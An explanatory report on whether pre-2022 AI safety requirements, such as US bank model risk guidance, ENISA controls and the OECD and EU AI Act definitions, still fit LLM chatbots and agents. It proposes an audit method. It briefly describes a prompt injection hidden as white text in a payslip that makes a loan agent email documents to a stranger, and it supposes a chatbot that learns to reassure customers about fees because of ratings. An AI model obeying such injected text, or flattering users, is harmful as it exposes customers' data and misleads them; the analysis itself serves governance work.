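# Which AI safety requirements survived the shift from predictive models to large language models

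## Predictive, generative and agentic systems, and the rules written before 2022

AI safety requirements are the duties, definitions and controls that public bodies set for people who build or use artificial intelligence. They range from binding law to voluntary advice. A bank supervisor may expect a bank to test a model before relying on it, a data protection law may entitle a person to an explanation, and a security agency may publish a list of attacks to guard against. Many of the texts in use were written before 2022 for systems that scored, classified or forecast, such as a model that estimates the chance of a loan default or flags a suspicious payment.

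OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought a different kind of system into everyday use, the large language model (LLM). An LLM is trained on very large amounts of text, generates text and can serve many tasks. Developers have since built agents on these models. An agent plans steps and acts through software tools, accounts or code. Regulators and companies now have to work out how far the older requirements fit, which depends largely on the assumptions about AI systems behind each requirement.

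### Three systems in one bank

A bank that lends to households might have a credit-scoring model and a website chatbot that answers questions about loans. It might also be about to offer customers an agent that gathers their documents and files the application.

The credit-scoring model is a predictive model, which returns a score, class or forecast for a defined task. It takes perhaps twenty facts about the applicant, such as income, debts, years in the current job and missed payments, and returns one number, the estimated probability of default. The bank's analysts trained the model on the bank's past loans, so they can look up the records behind it and they know which borrowers repaid. The model changes nothing by itself. A loan officer reads the score, or a cut-off rule that the bank wrote turns it into a yes or a no.

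The chatbot takes in whatever the customer types, standing instructions from the bank and often passages from the bank's product documents. It returns a paragraph or two, which may be worded differently each time. An outside company trained the underlying model, mostly on text that has nothing to do with this bank. Organisations increasingly take a pre-trained model and either use it directly or train it a little further on new data, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST. This chatbot cannot do anything to an account, but if it leads a customer to believe the wrong repayment fee, the customer may sign the wrong loan.

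The agent is the same kind of model, given a goal and some permissions. It reads payslips, bank statements, emails and web pages, all of them new input that nobody at the bank wrote or checked. Its output is a series of actions, such as downloading a statement, filling in a field and pressing "submit". Here too, an outside company trained the model, and another firm may have supplied the software that connects it to its tools. The agent can send personal documents to the wrong address, or file an application with an income figure it misread, before anyone has reviewed what it is doing.

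The boundaries are not sharp. Generative models can do predictive work, such as sorting text by sentiment, an example Vassilev and colleagues give. A bank could also ask an LLM for a credit score, though that would be rash. More sophisticated systems are not always more dangerous, either. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework for its examiners called *Super Intelligence*, after the US government's current term for AI. The OCC (2026) considers that a simple rules-based agent that is allowed to start transactions could present a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. It suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight.

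The division between these systems has had a practical effect for US banks since April 2026. That month the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the new guidance covers a scoring model but not a chatbot or an agent. The same footnote leaves banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems through their general risk management. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. For generative and agentic AI, the OCC (2026) announced only that the agencies planned a request for information. The November framework deals mainly with such systems, including their use in credit decisions,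 but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) interprets it as setting no supervisory expectations for banks.

### What the older rules took for granted

The 2011 guidance fits the scoring model almost perfectly. It divides a model into an input component, a processing component that turns inputs into estimates, and a reporting component that turns estimates into useful business information. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, relies on a similar view of models. It surveys 40 common algorithms, the threats to them and the available defences. The assumptions in both texts are implicit in their recommendations.

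One assumption is that a model has one task. The Federal Reserve and OCC start model development from "a clear statement of purpose" and warn banks about using a model outside the environment it was designed for. ENISA goes further and classifies the use of an application in unforeseen cases as human error. That is reasonable for a scoring model, since a model fitted to car loans should not be used to price mortgages. But customers constantly use chatbots in unforeseen ways, because they can type anything.

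Another is that the developer holds the training data. Under the 2011 guidance, developers should be able to demonstrate that their data suit the model, and ENISA advises removing suspicious samples from the training set. The US agencies do mention vendor models, and ENISA notes that one party may own the model while another owns the data. But in the case ENISA describes, a client must give a model provider access to its data. With the chatbot, the provider has the training data instead, and the bank may never see any of it.

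The older texts were also written for short outputs that someone can mark right or wrong. ENISA illustrates accuracy with a cat picture that a model labels "cat" with 95% confidence, and it recommends that a classifier show users the predicted class without the probability, to give attackers less information. The bank can similarly check its scoring model by waiting to see who defaults. No comparable event shows whether the chatbot explained a loan well. Its answer may state the interest rate correctly, describe the fee vaguely and omit the one condition that mattered to this customer.

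Lastly, the rules assume that a person acts on the output. The 2011 guidance discusses reports for decision makers, who need to understand a model's limits. ENISA calls an algorithm explainable if a human, such as a developer or auditor, can understand its decision and then explain it to an end-user. The assumption was never universal. ENISA's example of an attack is an autonomous car that brakes suddenly, and it quotes Recital 71 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as a decision from which people need protection. In both cases, though, an engineer decided in advance how the output would take effect, whereas the loan agent chooses each step as it goes, from whatever its permissions allow.

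### GPT-3 among the classifiers

ENISA's annex describes GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, using a scheme built around prediction. For each of 40 algorithms, the annex gives, where it can, the type of data, the learning paradigm, whether people can explain the decisions, and whether the algorithm provides an "accuracy", by which ENISA means the probability attached to a prediction. It lists GPT-3 under supervised learning and classification, as not explainable, and with "Yes" for accuracy, although the same row describes a model that produces "human-like text". ENISA elsewhere defines classification as predicting the class of given data points, such as deciding whether a picture shows a cat or a dog.

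There is something to be said for the entry. GPT-3 writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the system picks one. That is a classification with tens of thousands of classes, and in training the next token of the real text serves as the label. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

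$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

So the model does supply a probability of the wording, but the bank needs to know whether the answer is true. The chatbot can tell a customer that early repayment is free when the fee is two per cent, even if each word in the sentence was likely.

ENISA had no better category for GPT-3. Its table of learning paradigms lists classification, regression, clustering, dimensionality reduction and "rewarding" (learning from feedback on actions), but has no category for generation. The annex treats two other generative models differently. The GAN, a pair of competing networks that produces images, has an empty cell under learning paradigm. WaveNet, which generates audio, is listed under unsupervised learning with the entry "NLP task".

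The agency cautioned that its taxonomy was incomplete. But project teams were meant to use it to find the threats and controls for an algorithm, so the label affected which ones they found. ENISA noted that classification had many more examples of vulnerabilities than other paradigms because it was so popular. A team that looked up GPT-3 in 2021 would probably have found a good list of ways to fool a classifier.

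The first attack on that list is evasion, in which someone alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output. ENISA compares it to an optical illusion. For example, a loan applicant might discover that moving a small debt from one category to another turns a bad credit score into a good one. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the training data or the model itself to change how the model later behaves, for instance by planting false records of repaid loans so that a certain type of borrower looks safe.

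In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input that the model treats as instructions, against its operator's wishes. For example, an attacker could use white type on a payslip to instruct the loan agent to email the customer's documents to a stranger. The scoring model is immune because it takes an income figure from the payslip and has no instructions to override. Prompt injection was not among the six main threats and seven sub-threats that ENISA named in 2021. The 2025 index of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues lists it only under generative AI, whereas poisoning is listed under both predictive and generative AI.

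### Four styles of wording

How far a requirement can apply to newer systems depends on its wording as well as its assumptions. Technique-specific wording names the method to use or the attack to guard against, as in ENISA's "Add some adversarial examples to the training dataset". Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered to evade a model. Process-based wording requires an activity without fixing its result, as in ENISA's "Conduct a risk analysis of the ML application". Outcome-based wording states the result and leaves the method open, as in "Ensure that models are unbiased". Technology-neutral wording names no particular technology, as in the 2011 bank guidance: "Banks should identify the sources of risk and assess the magnitude."

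A clause is technology-neutral if it names no particular technology, and outcome-based if it demands a result rather than a process. A clause that leaves the method open will often avoid naming a technology too, but the two properties are separate. The 2011 sentence is technology-neutral and process-based, so a bank complies by identifying and assessing, whatever it finds. ENISA's "Ensure that models respect differential privacy to a sufficient degree" demands a result but defines it by one mathematical criterion, which is roughly that adding or removing any one person's record should barely change the probability of any output. A team that protected personal data well by some other means would still not meet the requirement.

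A neutral clause can still be tied to a technology by a definition elsewhere in the text. The 2011 sentence mentions no technology, but it concerns risk from "models", and the Federal Reserve and OCC limited that word to methods with quantitative output. The 2026 revision sets its limit in a footnote. People who read such texts clause by clause will tend to find them more neutral than they are.

Process-based requirements seem to have been common in this period. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected 16 risk assessment frameworks in November 2022 from governments, companies and other organisations, and classed 13 as procedural and three as descriptive. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they excluded higher-level frameworks without a fairly concrete assessment method, and because "procedural" describes a framework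 as a whole, which may still contain clauses of every style.

The table below includes newer texts that replaced or supplemented the older ones. It also includes the European Commission's original proposal for the EU AI Act, which ENISA was already telling project teams to watch in 2021. The labels in the last column are a judgement about most of each text, with the reason beside them. The issuers do not use these labels.

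| Text | Issuer and date | Legal force | Main style of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model risk guidance | Federal Reserve and OCC, April 2011 | Supervisory guidance, no longer current | Process-based: banks test, document and challenge models |
| GDPR, Recital 71 | European Union, 2016 | Guides the reading of a binding law | Outcome-based: people obtain human intervention and an explanation, by any method |
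| AI Act proposal | European Commission, April 2021 | None as a proposal; the Act as adopted is binding | Mixed: a risk management process, alongside results such as appropriate accuracy |
| Machine learning security controls | ENISA, December 2021 | Information only | Mixed: processes for general security, many named techniques for machine learning |
| Taxonomy of attacks | NIST (Vassilev and colleagues), March 2025 | Voluntary | Technique-specific: names attacks and mitigations |
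| Revised model risk guidance | Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC, April 2026 | No enforceable standards | Process-based: validation, monitoring, governance |
| Framework for bank examiners | OCC, November 2026 | Addressed to examiners | Process-based: examiners weigh controls against consequences |

US banks still have a duty to validate their scoring models, but that duty has less legal force than it did. In 2011 the US agencies told all banks to make their internal policies consistent with the "supervisory expectations" in their guidance on model risk. The 2026 revision keeps validation, monitoring and "effective challenge", which means critical review by independent experts. But the Federal Reserve and its partners now state that failure to follow the guidance will not in itself bring supervisory criticism, though they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that stem from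 poor management of model risk.

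## How to audit an old requirement

An audit of old frameworks has five steps. The auditor chooses frameworks with a text dated before 2022, splits each one into provisions, codes each provision's wording, tests the provision against a newer system and gives a verdict. A provision is a single duty, definition or control that can be tested separately. This is a working method, not an issued standard, but researchers in law, software engineering and medicine have tried most of its parts.

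### Choosing and splitting the texts

Frameworks can be hard to date because issuers often revise them in place. Xia and colleagues list release and update dates for the 16 risk assessment frameworks they collected in November 2022. Nine of the 16 first came out before 2022, but issuers updated three of those nine during 2022. One of the three is Canada's algorithmic impact assessment tool, which dates from 2019 and changed in the month of the search. An audit needs an archived copy, because an auditor who downloaded the latest version and labelled it "2019" might credit its writers with foresight they did not have.

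An auditor can also choose frameworks to prove a point, such as a list of attacks on image classifiers to show that the old rules are obsolete, or a page of principles to show that they are timeless. The best protection is to fix the selection rule and the list before reading the texts, and then to publish the result for every framework on the list. The nine older frameworks in Xia and colleagues' table would make a fair start, though they are all risk assessment tools and would reveal little about binding laws or security controls. Any list drawn up today also leans towards texts that are still easy to find, so it could miss a framework that its issuer quietly withdrew in 2023, which may well have aged worse than the rest.

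In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) developed rules for splitting a legal text into separate requirements, using Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems. They took the smallest numbered unit of the text and split it again wherever it contained more than one "shall", "must" or "may". Each item in a list inherited its subject and verb from the sentence that introduced the list. This produced 111 candidates. They reduced these to 87 requirements by removing four statements in Article 8, which only tells providers to meet the articles that follow, seven permissions, six statements about the European Commission and other bodies or parts of the Act, and seven phrases that merely introduce a list.

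A search for "shall" and "must" would miss most of the content of older guidance, which tended to use "should", and of the Federal Reserve's current guidance, which mostly describes what "sound practice" involves. The auditor also has to keep definitions, since one definition can determine whether anything else in the document applies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) takes a coarser approach, using one record per section by default, copied word for word from the primary text. Whichever rule the auditor picks, they have to apply it to both the old text and the current one. If they record a duty as one provision in the old text but split it into five in the current one, four of the five will look like additions.

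Coders then label each provision's wording as technique-specific, process-based or outcome-based, and note whether it is technology-neutral. Some provisions need two labels. Schnitzer and colleagues, who used a different scheme, classed 40 of their 87 requirements mainly as process, 20 as documentation and 27 as directly about AI-specific risks. They also allowed a second label where needed. Article 9.1, for instance, obliges providers both to establish a risk management system and to document it. Coders should label the wording before they run any tests, because a clause looks more technique-specific once they know it has failed.

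### Four tests and five verdicts

The reach test is whether the provision, read with its definitions, applies to the new system. The feasibility test is whether the people who owe the duty can carry it out on that system. The purpose test is whether carrying out the duty still achieves its purpose. The checkability test is whether someone outside the organisation could use the provision to tell a compliant system from a non-compliant one.

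The audit tests for checkability because a vague clause can pass the tests of reach, feasibility and purpose. An invented example is "Organisations should manage the risks of their systems appropriately." It applies to a loan agent, anyone can do it, and managing risk appropriately always serves the purpose of managing risk. The clause would pass those three tests in any decade. An audit with only those tests would reward vagueness, so the method itself would produce the finding that broad wording lasts longer.

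Real frameworks contain milder cases. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) point out that Article 15 of the AI Act requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness without defining how to assess them, and that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers whether an organisation has a policy or procedure, not what its model does under test. All three work for Eticas, which sells AI audits, so they have an interest in finding such gaps. The gap in the AI Act may be deliberate, because EU product law normally leaves technical detail to standards bodies, as Schnitzer and colleagues explain. An auditor should therefore test Article 15 together with its standards once they exist.

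Even specific rules can be hard to check. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but employers in effect decide whether the law applies to them, a problem that *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) calls "null compliance". An outsider who finds no published audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or concluded that it did not apply. When an audit takes place, the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

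The arithmetic leaves room too. The audit relies on an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing between ratios for a single position and ratios for pooled data. Suppose an employer fills two kinds of job, with these invented figures:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
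|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 40 of 80 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Office jobs | 2 of 20 (10%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 0.29 |
| Both together | 42 of 100 (42%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 1.00 |

The pooled figure is perfect, even though women do worse in both jobs. A rule that doesn't specify which row counts can't be used to tell a fair system from an unfair one.

The auditor should also run all four tests on the older predictive models, to identify problems that predate LLMs, such as a clause that nobody could check in 2015.

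The results lead to one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | When the auditor gives it |
|---|---|
| Kept | The provision passes all four tests, and people can carry it out as before |
| Kept with a new method | The wording passes, but people have to carry it out differently |
| Amended | The duty is still worth having, but only after a change to its wording or definitions |
| Failed | No modest change would make the provision work for the new system |
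| Missing | The new system needs a provision that the old framework lacks |

An auditor reaches the verdict "missing" by starting with what the new system needs and checking whether the old requirements cover it. The tests cannot produce this verdict because they need an old provision to examine.

### One clause and a loan chatbot

The 2011 US bank guidance on model risk included "outcomes analysis" in model validation. The Federal Reserve kept it in 2026, describing it as a comparison of "model outputs to corresponding real-world outcomes". The aim is to catch material errors and persistent deviations before they do much damage. For example, a bank might find that its credit-scoring model predicted defaults on 4% of a group of loans and that 7% defaulted. Outcomes analysis is harder to apply to the bank's chatbot.

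The clause does not cover the chatbot, because the chatbot's output is not quantitative. If the audit stopped there, every provision in the document would fail because of one definition, and nobody would learn anything about the provisions themselves. It is better to record the problem once, as a fault in the definition, and then assess each provision as if the definition covered the chatbot.

On feasibility, the bank has no defaults to wait for, but it can make a substitute. It can draw a sample of answers each month and have staff compare them with the product documents, where the early repayment fee is either two per cent or it isn't. So the bank can carry out the duty by a new method. (With an agent that files applications it would be easier, since the income on the form either matches the payslip or does not.)

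The comparison still serves its purpose, because staff who check the sample will find wrong fees. But they will find omissions only if they have a list of what a complete answer must contain.

The outcomes analysis clause is harder to check for the chatbot than for the scoring model. With the scoring model, borrowers supply the outcomes by repaying or defaulting, and an examiner can redo the calculation. With the chatbot, the bank produces the outcomes itself by deciding how many answers to read, who marks them and what counts as an error. It can claim to have done outcomes analysis whether it reads ten answers a month or ten thousand.

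The verdict here is "amended", because the duty needs a wider definition and a rule for how a bank obtains the outcomes. A reasonable auditor could prefer "kept with a new method".

### Revisions and experiments as evidence

Some verdicts can draw on the issuer's own later revision, because the issuer has presumably watched people try to carry out the requirement. But issuers revise for many reasons. The Federal Reserve attributes its 2026 revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. It expects the new text to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which doesn't imply that validation stops working at smaller banks. The revision also excludes generative and agentic AI, but the Federal Reserve reports no finding that validation or monitoring fails on them. A coder who marked every provision "failed" because of that exclusion would be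 mistaking a decision about scope for evidence that the provisions don't work.

People who study clinical guidelines have dealt with this problem for longer. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed 1,182 recommendations from NICE, the UK body that issues clinical guidance, counting each updated version as a new recommendation. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE updated or withdrew it. They counted 791 major updates and 163 minor ones, such as a fixed link or a clearer sentence. The major updates included evidence reviews that left the recommendation unchanged, so counting updates would exaggerate how much of the advice had gone wrong.

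An unrevised text is no easier to interpret, because the issuer may be satisfied with it or may not have got round to revising it. Revisions are useful only if the issuer records what it changed. *Updated recommendations*, an earlier comparison of old and new NICE guidelines, excluded 12 of its initial 21 updated guidelines, eight because they did not count as partial updates and four because they did not give the update status of each recommendation.

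The alternative is to look at technical findings directly. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* describes how Shekelle and colleagues did this in medicine. They searched for new evidence and surveyed clinical experts about 17 guidelines, concluded that 13 needed updating, and estimated that half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years. The main weakness was that nobody had validated their method for judging whether a guideline was out of date.

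The result of an AI experiment can depend heavily on its set-up. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published results from tests of whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal an email address placed in its context. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. An auditor checking whether an old duty to prevent leaks is feasible could reach very different answers depending on which figure they used. The figures also describe a model that is now several generations old.

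Hindsight can also distort an audit. ENISA published its list of controls in 2021, before prompt injection had a name. Someone who knows about prompt injection can read an old line about checking inputs as a defence against it, though a team following that line in 2021 would have checked file formats and number ranges. Auditors can limit this by writing down the purpose of each provision from the old document alone, before they open anything newer. Ideally, the person who runs the tests has not seen the revision. A verdict of "missing" describes what a framework lacks today and is no criticism of its writers, who may look careless in hindsight but could not have known.

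### When two coders disagree

Two people should code the provisions independently. Suppose they each sort 50 provisions into those that hold (kept, or kept with a new method) and those that do not (amended or failed), with these invented results:

| | Coder B: holds | Coder B: does not hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: holds | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Coder A: does not hold | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

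They agree on 38 of the 50, or 76%. Some of that agreement would have occurred by luck, since both of them say "holds" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two people would reach if they handed out the same totals at random:

$$p_e = \frac{37}{50}\cdot\frac{35}{50} + \frac{13}{50}\cdot\frac{15}{50} = 0.596$$

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.76 - 0.596}{1 - 0.596} \approx 0.41$$

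A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, anything above about 0.6 is "substantial", so 0.41 is mediocre. Yet coder A would report that 74% of the provisions hold and coder B 70%, which makes them look almost unanimous. An audit that published only these percentages would hide the coders' disagreements about 12 provisions, because those disagreements mostly cancel out in the totals.

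Published rates of agreement between raters on similar work vary widely. In Schnitzer and colleagues' study, four raters refined their instructions on a pilot set of 21 requirements before coding all 87. They reached 0.69 on a version of kappa for several raters, though one pair reached only 0.46 on which requirements address AI-specific risks. All four raters came from the same institution, and Schnitzer and colleagues note that their agreement shows consistency, not correctness. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of Australian universities' policies on generative AI, two coders agreed on 43 of 75 cases, with a kappa of 0.395. Much of the disagreement was over when a rule clearly prohibited something, and auditors of old requirements should expect similar difficulty choosing between "amended" and "kept with a new method".

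Kappa also depends on choices that readers rarely see, such as how to weight disagreements. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven governance measures on a four-point scale and agreed exactly on five. Kappa was 0.53 when every disagreement counted equally and 0.74 when near misses counted for less. A single changed rating would have moved the higher figure by about 0.13. The verdicts from "kept" to "failed" also form a rough scale, so either version is defensible if the auditor chooses it before seeing the ratings and also publishes the raw counts.

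### Survival and coverage

Once every provision has a verdict, two rates summarize the framework. The survival rate S is the share of old provisions that still hold. The coverage rate C is the share of current needs that the old provisions already met.

$$S = \frac{|\text{old} \cap \text{current}|}{|\text{old}|} \qquad C = \frac{|\text{old} \cap \text{current}|}{|\text{current}|}$$

The overlap contains the provisions judged "kept" or "kept with a new method". Counting amended provisions too gives a higher figure, and it is sensible to report both. An old provision that corresponds to three current ones counts once in S and three times in C.

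Suppose a bank wants to apply its 20-provision checklist for credit models to a new loan agent. It finds that 18 of the provisions still hold, but that the agent needs 60 in all, including limits on which tools it may use, protection against instructions hidden in documents, and a way to stop it halfway through a task. S, the share of old provisions that still hold, is 18/20, or 90%. C, the share of needed provisions that the old checklist supplies, is 18/60, or 30%. Both figures are correct, so people defending the old checklist or selling a new one will quote whichever supports their case.

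C depends on who draws up the list of current needs. The issuer's latest text is convenient to use, but it omits any needs the issuer overlooked. Galdon Clavell and colleagues checked their own taxonomy against an outside list, the 12 risk areas that NIST set out for generative AI in 2024. They found direct coverage of seven areas, partial coverage of four and no coverage of intellectual property. C is therefore 58% counting only direct coverage, or 92% including partial coverage. They explain that mapping outwards from their own categories would not have exposed the gap, because a category they lacked would never have appeared as a row. C also falls whenever someone lengthens the list, as when MITRE, a US non-profit, adds techniques to its catalogue of attacks, even if every old provision works as well as before.

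### Dates and missing words

Some published audits use quicker methods. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared the publication dates of 18 frameworks with the rise of agents, which they date from late 2024. They found that every binding framework was finished before or during that rise, and that only frameworks dated 2025 or later cover agents directly. But their own coverage table records a close match on agents for AIR 2024, a taxonomy that other researchers drew from regulations and company policies in 2024, and weaker matches for the AI Act and NIST's general AI risk framework. A framework's date is good evidence of what its writers could not have had in mind, but it doesn't reliably show what the text covers. Fraud laws written before email, for example, can still apply to fraud by email.

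Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, rely on vocabulary instead, reporting that the AI Act, NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and current frontier safety policies contain no references to "agent", "agentic" or autonomous AI systems. The claim about autonomy is wrong for the AI Act, because Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that operates "with varying levels of autonomy". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, consider the absence of a legal category for agents deliberate, because the legislature wanted a definition that would not need updating with each new architecture. They argue that an agent meets every element of that definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* reaches the same conclusion, and adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether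 it poses systemic risk.

The matter is not fully settled, because the European Commission calls its views preliminary and the courts interpret the Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had warned that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions. But his warning is about what the definition means, which a word search cannot settle.

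A word search can also pass a document that should fail. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance contains the word "agentic", but in a footnote that excludes such systems from its scope. An auditor who relied on the search would therefore wrongly pass the US guidance and wrongly fail the AI Act.

Larger databases have a similar problem. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports that an MIT project scored more than 1,000 AI governance documents on their coverage of various risks, and rated coverage as "good" only when a document made clear and specific references. The study of twenty jurisdictions removes technology-neutral provisions that have no traceable link to an instrument's content on general-purpose AI. These criteria are reasonable for finding out what governments have written about AI, but an audit that used them to judge whether old rules still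 work would discard or mark down technology-neutral provisions before testing them.

After finding that a rule covers agents, an audit still needs to check whether they can comply with it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. On their analysis, adding the word "agent" to the Act would change nothing, because the Act already covers these agents and the difficulty is compliance. This may not mean the requirement has failed. If a provider could build a loan agent whose changes in behaviour it can trace, the requirement is feasible, and its purpose is to keep untraceable agents off the market.

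## Checking whether the definitions still cover the system

An auditor should run the reach test on a framework's definitions first, because none of the later duties apply to the bank's chatbot if the definitions leave it out. Definitions are also well suited to an audit because several issuers have published an old and a new version, so anyone can compare the wording.

### Why the OECD added "content"

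The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted an influential early definition of an AI system in May 2019, in its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. The recommendation is not binding, but legislators borrowed its wording. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a collection of AI definitions and their histories, records the 2019 text and its revision on 8 November 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed the AI Act between those dates, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The four definitions compare as follows:

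| Element | OECD, 2019 | AI Act proposal, 2021 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Machine-based system | Software | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Techniques | None named | At least one from a list in Annex I | None named | None named |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Route to an output | Not stated | Not stated | Infers it from the input | Infers it from the input |
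| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | "such as" content, predictions, recommendations or decisions | "such as" predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Same as OECD, 2023 |
| What the outputs influence | Real or virtual environments | The environments the system interacts with | Physical or virtual environments | Physical or virtual environments |
| Autonomy | Varying levels | Not in the definition | Varying levels | Varying levels |
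| Learning after deployment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Varies between systems | Possible, not necessary |

The bank's scoring model makes a prediction, so it fits the 2019 definition. The chatbot's paragraph about early repayment fits less well because it doesn't forecast, recommend or decide anything. A provider could have used this to argue that a rule based on the 2019 definition didn't cover its chatbot. The obvious reply is that an LLM writes by predicting one token after another. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) accept that content can be understood technically as a sequence of predictions or decisions, and explain that it has a separate category because it is so common in generative systems.

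So adding "content" to the definition probably removed doubt about whether it covered chatbots, which it arguably did already. This was still worthwhile because a compliance officer should not need to understand token probabilities to find out whether a rule applies to a chatbot.

The words "such as" may turn out to matter more. The 2019 list of outputs was closed, so each new kind of output had to count as a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The 2023 list gives only examples. When the loan agent presses "submit" on a form, the click is probably a decision, but whether the definition covers the agent no longer depends on that.

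### Objectives that nobody defined

The OECD also dropped the phrase "human-defined objectives". A customer who tells the loan agent to apply for a car loan has defined an objective. The agent then sets itself smaller goals, such as finding the payslip for March, and might pass one of them to a second agent, which would then be working towards an objective that no person defined.

Training can have a similar effect. Suppose the chatbot's supplier trained it on customer ratings, and customers rated reassuring answers higher. The chatbot might learn to reassure people about fees, though nobody asked it to. The European Commission calls such objectives implicit. It says they may come from the training data or from a system's interaction with its environment, and that an observer may have to deduce them from the system's behaviour.

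Under the 2019 wording, a developer could have argued that a system with such objectives was not an AI system. The argument would have been weak, because people had still chosen the training method and the customer had given the instruction. But it would have been strongest for the systems that had moved furthest from what anyone wanted, and a safety rule should not exclude those systems.

Some evidence suggests that neither repair was essential. The US Congress copied the 2019 definition into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, including "human-defined objectives" and the three kinds of output. That statute still supplies the legal definition. In its November 2026 framework for examiners, the OCC defines "Super Intelligence" by reference to the statute, adding only the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technologies. A US regulator is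 therefore applying the unrepaired wording, apparently without difficulty, to the same systems that the OECD was concerned about.

The 2019 definition counts as "amended" because the OECD changed its wording, which removed real doubts. Someone who gave more weight to US practice could defend calling it "kept".

### The EU's list of techniques

In the Commission's 2021 proposal, software counted as AI only if its developers had used at least one technique from Annex I. The annex listed three groups of techniques. The first was machine learning, including deep learning. The second was logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists. The third covered statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

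An LLM would easily have met the proposal's definition because it is a product of deep learning. The proposal also named "content" as an output nineteen months before ChatGPT, so the EU could have covered chatbots without dropping the list of techniques in Annex I. The list's main problem was that it was too broad. "Statistical approaches" could describe a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales, and "optimisation methods" could describe a delivery company's route planner. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed keeping only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The final Article 3(1) names no techniques and closely follows the OECD's revised wording.

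The techniques still appear elsewhere, however. Recital 12 of the Act lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that let a system infer, and the European Commission's guidelines expand on both. For logic- and knowledge-based approaches, the guidelines give nearly the same examples as Annex I did, including knowledge representation, inductive logic programming and expert systems, and add search and optimisation from the old statistical group. A company that wants to know whether its software is an AI system will therefore still end up comparing it with a list of techniques, although the list is now in non-binding guidelines.

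### The credit-scoring model in dispute

The guidelines leave little doubt that the Act's definition covers the chatbot. The Commission gives language models that learn to predict the next token as an example of self-supervised learning, and it mentions GPT technology when it explains "content". The guidelines also support the Commission's preliminary view that the Act covers agents. They include software ecosystems in virtual environments, so an agent that files a form on a website should count as influencing one.

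The main disputes that remain concern older and simpler systems, among them the bank's scoring model. Many banks score applicants with logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k$$

Here *p* is the probability of default, each *x* is a fact about the applicant, and each *β* is a weight. Software finds the weights that make the bank's record of repayments and defaults most probable.

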